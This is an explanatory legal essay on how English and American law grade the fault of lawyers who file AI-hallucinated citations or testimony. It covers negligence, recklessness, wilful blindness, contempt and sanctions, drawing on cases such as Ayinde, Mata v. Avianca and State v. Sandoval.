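# Recklessness, negligence and reliance on AI: how the law judges people who delegate judgment to machines

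## Degrees of fault and reliance on a machine

When someone acts on a computer's incorrect output, legal responsibility falls on people. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, fine it or strike it off a professional register. Courts and regulators ask how far the lawyer, doctor, driver or official who relied on it was at fault. Fault can range from none to deliberate wrongdoing, and its degree can decide whether a person owes nothing, pays compensation, loses a career or goes to prison.

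In a hypothetical example, a solicitor signs a written argument for court that an AI model drafted. It cites nine earlier cases. Eight are real, but the model made up the ninth, including a plausible name, a year and a few lines of judicial reasoning. Engineers call this a hallucination, meaning false content that an AI model presents as fact. Invented citations are no longer unusual, and the English High Court dealt with some in *Ayinde* in 2025.

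The legal answer depends on what the solicitor was thinking, even though the judge reads the same false page in every scenario. She may have looked up all nine cases in a reputable database, where a faulty entry seemed to confirm the ninth. It is then hard to say what more she should have done. She may never have heard of models inventing things, and it did not occur to her to check. She may have read about the problem but been short of time and taken the chance. She may have thought the ninth case seemed too good to be true and deliberately avoided finding out. Or she may have looked for it, found nothing and signed anyway.

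### From carelessness to intent

Negligence, the lowest degree of fault, is failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, whatever the actor was thinking. An early English authority for this test is *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). The defendant built a haystack close to his neighbour's cottages, dismissed warnings that it might catch fire and said he would chance it. The haystack and the cottages burned. His counsel argued that no common standard would work because prudence "varies so with the varying faculties of men", a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. The court rejected this argument and held that people of poor judgment owe their neighbours as much care as anyone else.

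For professionals the comparison is with a competent member of the profession. Lawyers speak of the standard of care, the level of care the law demands of a person in a given role. So the solicitor who had never heard of hallucinations gains nothing from her ignorance if a competent solicitor would have known, and by now it is difficult to imagine one who would not. (A client who sues her must still prove that the carelessness caused a loss.)

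Gross negligence is a very large departure from reasonable care. How large it must be depends on the legal system and on what is at stake, and English manslaughter law sets a high threshold. The Court of Appeal's *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004) concerned two hospital doctors whose patient, a healthy man of 31, developed an infection after a routine knee operation and died of toxic shock. For two days his pulse stayed high and his blood pressure low, and nurses raised concerns more than once. Blood results that pointed to possible infection were on the hospital computer by 9.47 on the Saturday evening, but neither doctor looked at them. One assumed that the nurses would tell him of anything abnormal, and the other assumed that the laboratory would flag it.

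The trial judge told the jury that even very serious mistakes were "nowhere near enough" for manslaughter. The conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad" and show indifference to an obviously serious risk to life. The jury convicted both men, and the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. Both had said that they acted in good faith and did not realise how ill the patient was, but they could still be guilty because gross negligence depends on how serious the lapse was, judged objectively. They had assumed that all was well because a system had not reported a problem, an assumption familiar to people who work with software.

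American criminal law sorts states of mind more finely. Its reference point is the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, wrote for state legislatures. Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews twenty-five states whose rules on culpability show its influence. Section 2.02, in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, distinguishes four kinds of fault:

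- A person acts negligently who "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk", where failing to perceive it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would observe.
- A person acts recklessly who "consciously disregards" a risk of that kind, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- A person acts knowingly who is aware that the relevant circumstance exists or, where the offence concerns a result, is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow.
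- A person acts purposely whose "conscious object" is to do the act or bring about the result. For a surrounding circumstance, it is enough to know of it, or to believe or hope that it exists.

The Code's negligence is harder to prove than ordinary civil negligence because it requires a gross deviation, which is roughly what English lawyers call gross negligence. The Code distinguishes recklessness from negligence by whether the person saw the risk, not by how big the risk was, and it describes the risk in the same words for both. Where a criminal statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a person who failed to think about the risk commits no crime under such a statute.

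A solicitor who knew that AI can hallucinate cases but signed a filing without checking it consciously disregarded a risk. She was reckless if the risk was substantial and signing without checking was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding solicitor would do. A solicitor who searched for the cited case, couldn't find it and signed anyway knew that the citation was false, or was almost certain that it was. If she signed in order to mislead the judge, she acted with purpose and in bad faith, the dishonest or improper state of mind that some court sanctions require.

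The remaining case is the solicitor who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. This is wilful blindness, and the law often treats it as knowledge. The United States Supreme Court defined its limits in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, available on FindLaw), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American company. It bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote Pentalpha a reassuring letter.

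The Court required that the defendant personally believe the fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Pentalpha had done both. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought that too loose, because someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of it but did not is negligent. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy.

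The requirement of deliberate action matters a good deal to people who rely on machines, because most failures to check AI output are omissions. A solicitor who recognises a risk and signs anyway is reckless on this test, but not wilfully blind. To be wilfully blind, she would have to act to avoid finding out, for example by telling a trainee to leave the ninth case out of the citation check. The incomplete check would then protect her about as little as the attorney's letter protected Pentalpha. The Model Penal Code is less demanding. Under section 2.02(7), awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes that it does not exist, and the Code does not require any step to avoid finding out.

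### The person who never thought about the risk

The hardest case is the solicitor who never thought of the danger. She was negligent, but whether she was also reckless depends on which of two meanings of "reckless" applies. A case about a fire behind a shop shows why the choice matters.

Two boys aged 11 and 12 went into a yard in the early hours, lit some newspapers, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. At their trial for arson, everyone accepted that neither boy had seen any risk that the fire would spread. The judge nonetheless followed an earlier decision, *R v Caldwell*, and told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable man. The jury could make no allowance for the boys' age, and it convicted them.

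In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, allowed the boys' appeal and abandoned *Caldwell*. According to the law report in Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a person in a criminal damage case is now reckless about a result only if they were "aware of a risk that it would occur" and taking that risk was unreasonable in the circumstances they knew about. The Lords held that nobody should face conviction for a serious crime because stupidity or lack of imagination kept them from noticing a danger. They made an exception for people who miss the risk because they have got themselves drunk. Crosby, a law lecturer at the University of Teesside, would bring back an objective form of recklessness that takes account of what the particular defendant was capable of. That test would presumably still clear an eleven-year-old, but it might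 well cover a solicitor who was capable of noticing the risk and failed to.

American civil law, by contrast, judges recklessness objectively. The main authority is the US Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America et al. v. Burr et al* (2007), which concerned a federal statute that obliges insurers to tell customers when a credit report has led to a worse price. An insurer that breaks the rule negligently owes the customer's actual losses. If the breach is wilful, the customer can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and can also seek punitive damages. The Court held that "wilful" covers recklessness, and that civil recklessness means running an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". The Court added in a footnote that criminal recklessness also requires the offender's subjective knowledge.

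So the solicitor who never thought about the risk is not reckless under *R v G* or the Model Penal Code, however obvious the risk was. She may be reckless under the *Safeco* test if the risk was obvious and substantially greater than the risk that ordinary carelessness creates.

The subjective and objective versions of recklessness differ over what makes the conduct wrong. On the subjective view, the wrong is choosing to run a known risk to someone else, so a person who did not notice the danger was not reckless. On the objective view, the wrong depends on how large and obvious the danger was, whether or not the person noticed it. The subjective view suits a criminal court, where a conviction brands a person as blameworthy. The objective view is easier to defend when the consequence is damages, partly because excusing inattention would give people a reason to stay inattentive. In practice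 the two views differ less than they seem to, because nobody can read a defendant's mind and a jury may infer awareness from how obvious the risk was. A solicitor whose regulator has warned her about invented cases, for example, will struggle to persuade anyone that she was unaware of the risk.

Still, some people do not think about the risk of error, and machines make this more common. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Hardly any of them can have considered the earlier malfunction and decided to accept the risk. A subjective test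 of recklessness will tend to miss people who do not think about the risk, and they may be a large share of those who sign machine-written documents.

An objective test can also be more lenient than a subjective one. Safeco had sent no notices to first-time customers because it thought a price could not "increase" if there was no earlier price. The Court rejected that reading but found it reasonable, because the statute was unclear and no appeals court had ruled on the point. Safeco was therefore not reckless, and the Court said that evidence of bad faith could not have changed that. On this reasoning, a company that suspects it is breaking the law is not reckless if a reasonable reading of the statute would allow its conduct.

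Sixteen years later, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the US Supreme Court declined to extend that protection to the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for payment to the government. The case concerned retail pharmacies accused of misreporting their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes. The Court looked to what the defendants themselves believed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023) notes that it was unanimous. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) explains that *Safeco* survived because it had interpreted a different word in a different statute. In American law, the meaning of "reckless" therefore depends on which statute uses the word.

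### How much care is reasonable

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and the best-known attempt to put that into figures comes from New York harbour. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from its moorings and sank. Its attendant, whose hours were apparently 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., was ashore. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand answered with three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

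B < P × L

On the facts, Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during the working hours of daylight.

Suppose a hotel has a loose handrail that would cost £300 to fix. If the hotel leaves it alone, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a guest will fall this year and suffer an injury valued at £60,000. The expected loss is £600, so the hotel is negligent if it does nothing. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be £60, and the hotel would not have to make the repair under the formula. These calculations assume that the repair removes the whole danger. If it only halved the original risk, it would reduce the expected loss by £300, the same as the cost of the work, and the hotel would not be negligent under the formula for leaving the handrail alone.

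Many lawyers think this leaves out what matters most, because the formula adds costs and injuries together regardless of who bears them. When the hotel skips the repair, it keeps the £300 and the guest breaks a hip. Theorists of corrective justice see negligence as a wrong that one person does to another, so they think a hotel cannot justify exposing a guest to serious danger just by showing that safety would have cost it more. Judges also rarely have reliable figures for P or L. Htin acknowledges the non-economic theories but keeps the formula because it turns an abstract duty into decisions about where to spend money. That seems fair, since the formula forces a defendant to explain why an easy precaution was not worth taking, which would be difficult for a solicitor who had nine cases to look up.

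Strict liability holds a person responsible for harm without proof of carelessness or any worse state of mind. For example, a manufacturer must pay when its defective product injures a customer. Criminal law restricts strict liability more, and the Model Penal Code allows it mainly for minor offences called violations.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, usually that of employer and employee. A law firm may therefore owe damages for a solicitor's negligence even if its own training and supervision were faultless.

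Vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer whom the law recognises, and software is not one. This matters more as AI moves from drafting text to taking actions. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or changing files. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of a system that finds the best train from Paris to London and also books the ticket. Krook worries about what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap", in which nobody may be to blame because neither the developer nor the user could predict what the agent would do. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risks are common knowledge, and offences based on intent for users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

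The work of agents is also harder to check. The solicitor needs at most an afternoon to verify her document against a source that does not depend on the machine. An agent's overseer, the person charged with watching, approving or correcting what it does, may face ten thousand messages sent overnight, or code too intricate for anyone in the building to follow. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. In one such method, a second model looks for errors and passes the doubtful items to a person. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, that person will never see the mistakes they share.

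## Contempt of court for unchecked AI citations

Contempt of court is conduct that interferes with the administration of justice, and a judge can punish it with a fine or prison. Invented cases interfere because opponents and judges waste hours looking for decisions that do not exist. But whether an English lawyer who files them is in contempt depends on what the lawyer believed about the cases at the time.

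The main English authority on AI citations is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson dealt with lawyers from two unrelated lawsuits. They were exercising the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 case, which is the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. Under this jurisdiction, a judge who comes across something troubling in a case can refer the lawyers to a hearing where they must explain themselves.

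### Five cases that nobody could find

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council in London for not housing him while it reviewed his application for help. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him and instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister. She drafted and signed grounds of claim stating that the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide accommodation during a review. The Act provides only that the council "may" do so. She also cited five cases that do not exist. One, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates.

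The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times but never received any. Instead, she drafted a reply to the council. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, told a paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it. The reply dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and denied that the council was owed any further explanation.

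The council applied for its wasted costs, and Mr Justice Ritchie heard the application in April. Forey told him that she kept copies of cases in a box, along with a list of what each case decided, and that she had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. Ritchie rejected her explanation because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist.

Her account had changed by the time of the Hamid hearing in May. She now said she had never kept paper copies and did not think she had told the judge otherwise. She still denied using AI tools for research, but said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. She could not produce her list of cases because she had deleted it, on the advice of a senior member of her chambers. She also disclosed that documents she had drafted for a different case, in the County Court, cited several more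 cases that do not exist.

### A client's research in the solicitor's statement

In the second, much larger lawsuit, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, both filed witness statements that relied on legal authorities in a side dispute about a deadline. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the dispute. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or were irrelevant to the point.

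Al-Haroun said he had found the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had trusted them completely. Hussain admitted he had used his client's research without checking it. His own barrister told the court that this "could not be worse", and the judges found it extraordinary that a solicitor had relied on a client for legal research rather than the other way round.

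### What a court can do

A lawyer who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments or the official law reports. The High Court of Justice held that the duty also covers a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as a lawyer must answer for a trainee's work. The judges said that the critical safeguard is to check the output. They doubted that it would help much to tell the AI tool not to answer when it is unsure, which one tribunal had suggested as a way to reduce the danger.

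For lawyers who break their duties, the judges listed responses that run from public criticism to a police investigation:

| Response | What it requires | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonishment | No fixed degree of fault | Criticism in a published judgment, which is rarely enough by itself |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused a party unnecessary expense | The lawyer pays those costs |
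| Striking out | In the example the judges gave, an abuse of the court's process | The claim or appeal ends |
| Referral to a regulator | A likely breach of professional rules | An investigation and possible discipline |
| Contempt proceedings | Knowledge that the material is false, or no honest belief that it is true | Up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as deliberately using false material to pervert the course of justice | Prosecution, with a maximum sentence of life |

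Negligence is enough for a wasted costs order. It will usually be enough for a referral too, because the judges thought false citations were likely to breach the professional rules whether or not the lawyer meant to mislead anyone. Only contempt and the criminal offence require more than negligence. In choosing between the responses, a court considers how the false material came to be filed, how much time and money other people lost because of it, and whether the lawyer gave a prompt, full and truthful explanation.

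Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He was sure that their conduct had been improper and unreasonable, which are more serious findings than negligence, but he was unsure whether it had been negligent. Forey would have been negligent if she had taken the text from an AI tool without checking it, but he could not tell whether she had used one.

In *Zhang v Chen* (2024), a court in British Columbia, Canada, also ordered a lawyer to pay costs for the extra work she had caused by citing two fake cases that ChatGPT had suggested. She said she had no idea they might be false. The judge called citing fake cases "tantamount to making a false statement to the court" and told her to check all her other files before the court for similar material.

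Striking out a case can be harsher than a costs order because it may deprive a party of a hearing. In *Bandla*, decided a month before *Ayinde*, a solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 cases that do not exist. He argued that his points were sound even if the authorities were not. The judge struck out his appeal without having to decide whether he had known the cases were false. That seems fair when the person who filed the citations also loses the appeal, but it would be much harder to justify against a client who had no part in the research.

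The one English example at the top of the range did not involve AI. A barrister deliberately arranged for another person to put a fake authority before a court, and went to prison for 12 months.

### Knowledge, or no honest belief

The High Court of Justice held that "mere negligence as to the falsity of the material is insufficient" for contempt. The person must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. Hussain did not meet this test because the judges were satisfied that he did not realise the citations were false, despite what they called his "lamentable failure" to check them. They found it striking that one fake decision carried the name of the judge who would read it, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail.

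That is good evidence that Hussain was not trying to trick anyone. It is weaker evidence that he believed the cases were real, because a solicitor who did not care could have overlooked the judge's name just as easily. The judges did not discuss that possibility separately. They had his prompt admission and his client's acceptance of responsibility, and nothing suggested that he had doubted the research.

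They took a different view of Forey and saw two possible explanations for her citations. She might have included fake cases deliberately, which would be a clear contempt. Or she might have used AI to produce her list of cases or parts of her draft, in which case her signed denial was untrue, which would also be a contempt. Either way, there was enough for contempt proceedings.

On the second explanation, the contempt is the false statement about AI, not the failure to check. If Forey had admitted at the start that she had copied the cases from a chatbot and believed them, she would have been in much the same position as Hussain. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to own up, since a false denial puts them at risk of prison rather than the costs and referral to the regulator that follow an honest admission of carelessness.

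Forey had suggested another explanation, that she had taken the false cases from AI summaries in a search engine without recognising them as AI. If so, she might have been innocent of both the deception and the lie. The judges noted that her lawyers had not directly argued this and had offered no evidence for it. They did not have to rule it out at this stage, because they were deciding only whether she might have committed a contempt.

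Ritchie had already found that she put the cases in intentionally, "not caring whether they existed or not", having taken them from an unknown source that was certainly not a law report. This is close to recklessness, and may be the same thing. Under *R v G*, a reckless person must be aware of the risk. Someone who does not care whether a case exists may have seen that it could be false and used it anyway, or may never have thought about it. A barrister who copies authorities from a source that is plainly not a law report has most likely seen the risk, although Ritchie did not say so.

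Ritchie's finding fits the honest-belief test more easily. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a leading case on fraud, the House of Lords treated a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker knew it was false, did not believe it, or was reckless about whether it was true. Lord Herschell thought such recklessness was a form of disbelief, because someone who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. On that reasoning, Ritchie's finding would have been enough for contempt by itself. Sharp and Johnson did not rely on it, perhaps because Forey had not formally given evidence to Ritchie and much of the correspondence was still confidential when he ruled.

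Recklessness and the absence of honest belief can also come apart. Suppose a solicitor knows that her AI tool invents one citation in twenty, and she files nine of its citations unchecked. She can honestly believe in each case, because each has a 95 per cent chance of being real. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine is false is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

She has knowingly taken a more than one-in-three risk of misleading the court, for no good reason. Most people would call that reckless, and it would probably count as reckless under the Model Penal Code. Under the English contempt test she has a respectable defence, because she believed that every case she cited was real. That test was designed for false statements by people who know something about the facts, and it fits less well for someone who passes on a machine's statements knowing only how often it is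 wrong.

It is also hard to prove what someone believed. In *Olsen*, decided a few months before *Ayinde*, two people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision to fight the enforcement of a Danish judgment for more than €5.8 million. They said the summary had come from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to summon them for contempt. He doubted that any judge could be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that they had known the summary was fake, and nobody could force them to say who had supplied it. They might have been worse off if they had given a detailed explanation that turned out to be false, as the judges suspected Forey had done.

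### Why the court did not prosecute

English contempt procedure has two stages. A judge first asks whether someone may have committed a contempt. If so, the judge decides whether starting proceedings is the right response. Forey's case passed the first stage and stopped at the second, and Sharp and Johnson gave five reasons:

- Contempt proceedings are summary, and some of the disputed facts would have been difficult to settle in them.
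- The people who trained Forey, supervised her and gave her work might also have been at fault, and a case against her alone could not deal with that.
- A judge had already criticised her in public, and her regulator was going to investigate.
- She was extremely junior, was apparently working beyond her competence, and had difficulties at home and at work.
- The court's main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of using AI for legal research without checking it.

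Referral to a regulator is a weak reason not to prosecute, because the judges expected to refer most lawyers who file false citations, and so it would protect nearly everyone. The last reason could as easily support a prosecution, which would certainly have got the profession's attention. Forey's inexperience and her supervisors' possible failures are better reasons, and a senior partner with a research budget could not rely on either.

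The judges said that their decision was "not a precedent" and that lawyers who fail to check risk severe sanction. They referred Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain to their regulators, whose later decisions are matters of professional discipline. Amadigwe was at fault for responding inadequately after the council told him plainly that the cases did not exist. The judges completely cleared the paralegal because she had passed every query to the barrister or her supervisor and done as she was told.

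The High Court has more room to be severe when deciding whether to prosecute a lawyer than when deciding whether the lawyer's conduct could be contempt. The honest-belief test for contempt rests partly on Court of Appeal decisions from 2013 and 2023, which High Court judges must follow. They cannot treat negligence alone as contempt, but they can choose to prosecute a lawyer whom Sharp and Johnson might have spared. The test may also catch more lawyers as warnings make it harder for them to claim that they trusted a chatbot completely. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned in January 2024 that misleading a court with AI output, even inadvertently, would be "incompetent and grossly negligent".

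### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

The New Mexico Supreme Court went further in *State v. Sandoval* in 2026. Oscar Renee Sandoval had been sentenced to life for murdering the mother of his children and was appealing against his conviction. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that his lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

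The brief he filed described evidence that nobody had given at the trial. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers, and three real people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. Some of the invented evidence concerned the gunman's clothing and appearance, or threats that Sandoval had supposedly made. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions.

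A false account of testimony is harder to check than a false citation, because anyone can look up a published case online, but checking what a witness said requires the trial record. Aarons had given a transcript to ChatGPT, so he could have compared the summary with it before signing. He admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law, and that he had not told Sandoval about the false statements or the proceedings that followed.

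All five justices held him in direct contempt. They ordered him to pay $5,000 to the state bar's client protection fund and barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary proceedings were over. They also referred him to the disciplinary board, struck all the briefs in the appeal, and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval, whose appeal will be briefed again.

Aarons called it "an honest mistake" and said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate facts. The justices had trouble accepting that anyone could be so unaware. Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked him whether he watched the news, and said that lawyers' reliance on hallucinations was an "above-the-fold story every single day". She was asking about what he should have known, as lawyers do when they argue about negligence, or about recklessness in the objective sense that the US Supreme Court used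 in *Safeco*.

Neither Scarcella nor Bot Mutiny reports a finding that Aarons knew the testimony was false or had doubts about it. Scarcella describes the contempt as a failure to verify the filing. If Aarons trusted the summary, he had an honest belief in it, and an English court would have had to treat him like Hussain. The justices also found that he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client", which may have influenced the result. They issued the order as nonprecedential, so it does not make every unchecked AI brief a contempt in New Mexico.

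The procedure depends on whether the contempt is direct or indirect. In New Mexico, direct contempt takes place in the presence of the court and indirect contempt takes place elsewhere, as Grant County Beat's *Supreme Court lifts $1,000 limit on punitive contempt fines* explains. Judges can punish direct contempt summarily, with fewer safeguards for the accused. The New Mexico Court of Appeals (2023) overturned the direct contempt conviction of a lawyer who had broken Covid screening rules that restricted access to a courthouse. It held that this was at most indirect contempt, so the trial judge should not have dealt with it summarily.

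Aarons presumably prepared his brief in an office, but the justices treated the contempt as direct. The classification probably made little difference to him, because he could respond in writing and at a hearing, and he admitted the central facts. It could matter a great deal to a lawyer who denies using AI, as Forey did, because the court would have to decide whom to believe.

New Mexico also distinguishes remedial contempt, which pressures a person into obeying an order, from punitive contempt, which punishes past behaviour. The $5,000 fine looks punitive, because Aarons could do nothing to avoid paying it. An English court can impose up to two years in prison, and this harsher penalty may help to explain why the two courts draw the line for contempt in different places. A court has less reason to insist on proof of dishonesty when it is fining a careless lawyer than when it may imprison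 one. The English courts can punish carelessness with costs orders and leave contempt for people who lie or do not care what is true.

New Mexico judges are now drafting separate AI guidelines for lawyers, people who represent themselves and court staff. KANW (2026) reports that two of the judges told state legislators about the Aarons case to show why guidelines are needed. In England, where lawyers already had plenty of guidance, Sharp and Johnson thought the two cases before them proved that publishing more would not be enough. They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that everyone in their organisations checks AI output, and warned that the court would ask at future Hamid hearings whether they had done so.

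## Sanctions in American courts

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as filed too late, and Mata's lawyers responded by citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge Castel (2023) sanctioned the lawyers. A sanction is a penalty or order that a court imposes for misconduct during a lawsuit. American judges have several separate powers to impose sanctions, which require different degrees of fault.

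### Mata v. Avianca

Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the answer. He had about thirty years' experience, all in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for claims against it, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the answer. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

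The lawyers eventually admitted that ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions. A seventh, *Zicherman*, did not exist as cited, although the Supreme Court had decided a real case of that name on a different point. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, counts seven fake cases in total, while Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, counts nine, the number of decisions Castel ordered the lawyers to produce.

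Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca challenged the cases. Instead they took ten weeks to admit anything:

- On 15 March 2023 Avianca told the court that it could not find most of the cases. Schwartz read this and did not withdraw them. LoDuca forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it.
- On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time because he was on vacation, which was a lie. Schwartz was the one who was away.
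- On 25 April LoDuca swore an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the fake decisions attached. It did not mention ChatGPT. Nor did it disclose that Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and failed to find it.
- On 25 May Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT, but only to "supplement" his research. At the hearing he conceded that it had been his research.

Schwartz also gave two accounts of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. He first suggested that the answer had reassured him, and later said it had confirmed his suspicions.

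Castel found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because he knew of facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist, and he avoided confirming it. Castel called this conscious avoidance, another name for wilful blindness. In Castel's view, poor research alone would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith.

The finding against LoDuca is harder to defend on that ground. He testified that it never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus. Castel held that LoDuca had consciously avoided the facts by not reading Avianca's challenge, even after the April orders. But wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* requires more than failing to read a document, and it is hard to see how LoDuca could have believed a warning he had not read.

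Castel had better evidence in LoDuca's lie about the vacation and in the affidavit, which LoDuca swore was true without knowing whether it was. A glance at the attachments would have alerted LoDuca that something was wrong. One of them, *Varghese*, began as a claim over one man's death, turned into a complaint by a different man who had missed a flight, and stopped without a conclusion.

Castel also found that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith when he signed the document without making any inquiry. On this view, an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but making none at all is bad faith. That part of the ruling would apply to many lawyers who never lied to anyone.

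Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly and severally on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm, so the court could collect the whole sum from any of them. The money went to the court because Avianca had not asked for its costs. The lawyers also had to send the ruling to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the firm said it had made a good-faith mistake in not believing that technology could invent cases.

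### The separate powers

Castel considered sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a statute known as section 1927, and the court's inherent power. Appeals courts also have two rules of their own.

| Power | Conduct it covers | Fault it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Papers filed in a federal trial court, except in discovery (the exchange of evidence) | An unreasonable inquiry, whatever the lawyer believed |
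| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | The same papers | Appeals courts disagree |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Multiplying the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" | Bad faith in some courts, recklessness in others |
| Inherent power | Abuse of the judicial process | Bad faith for an award of legal fees, unsettled for other sanctions |
| Appellate Rule 38 | Frivolous appeals | The rule names no state of mind, but some courts require recklessness |
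| Appellate Rule 46 | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or breach of a court rule | The rule names no state of mind |

Trial courts usually sanction lawyers under Rule 11. A lawyer who files a paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This is a negligence standard. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days, a period called the safe harbour. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again.

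Rule 11 does not always cover invented quotations, because a lawyer can attach a false quotation to a correct statement of law. That happened in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The judge thought the brief's legal arguments were valid, and relied on the court's inherent power instead of Rule 11.

Section 1927 makes lawyers pay the extra costs they cause by dragging out a case. Castel declined to use it because he thought the fake cases, though harmful in several ways, had not caused delay. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, also read the statute narrowly in January 2026. Elrod explains that the court cancelled an order for about $13,000 against a lawyer who had sued on false allegations, because the falsehoods came to light early and so had not multiplied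 the proceedings. For the same reason, section 1927 will often not apply to an invented citation that the other side spots within a week.

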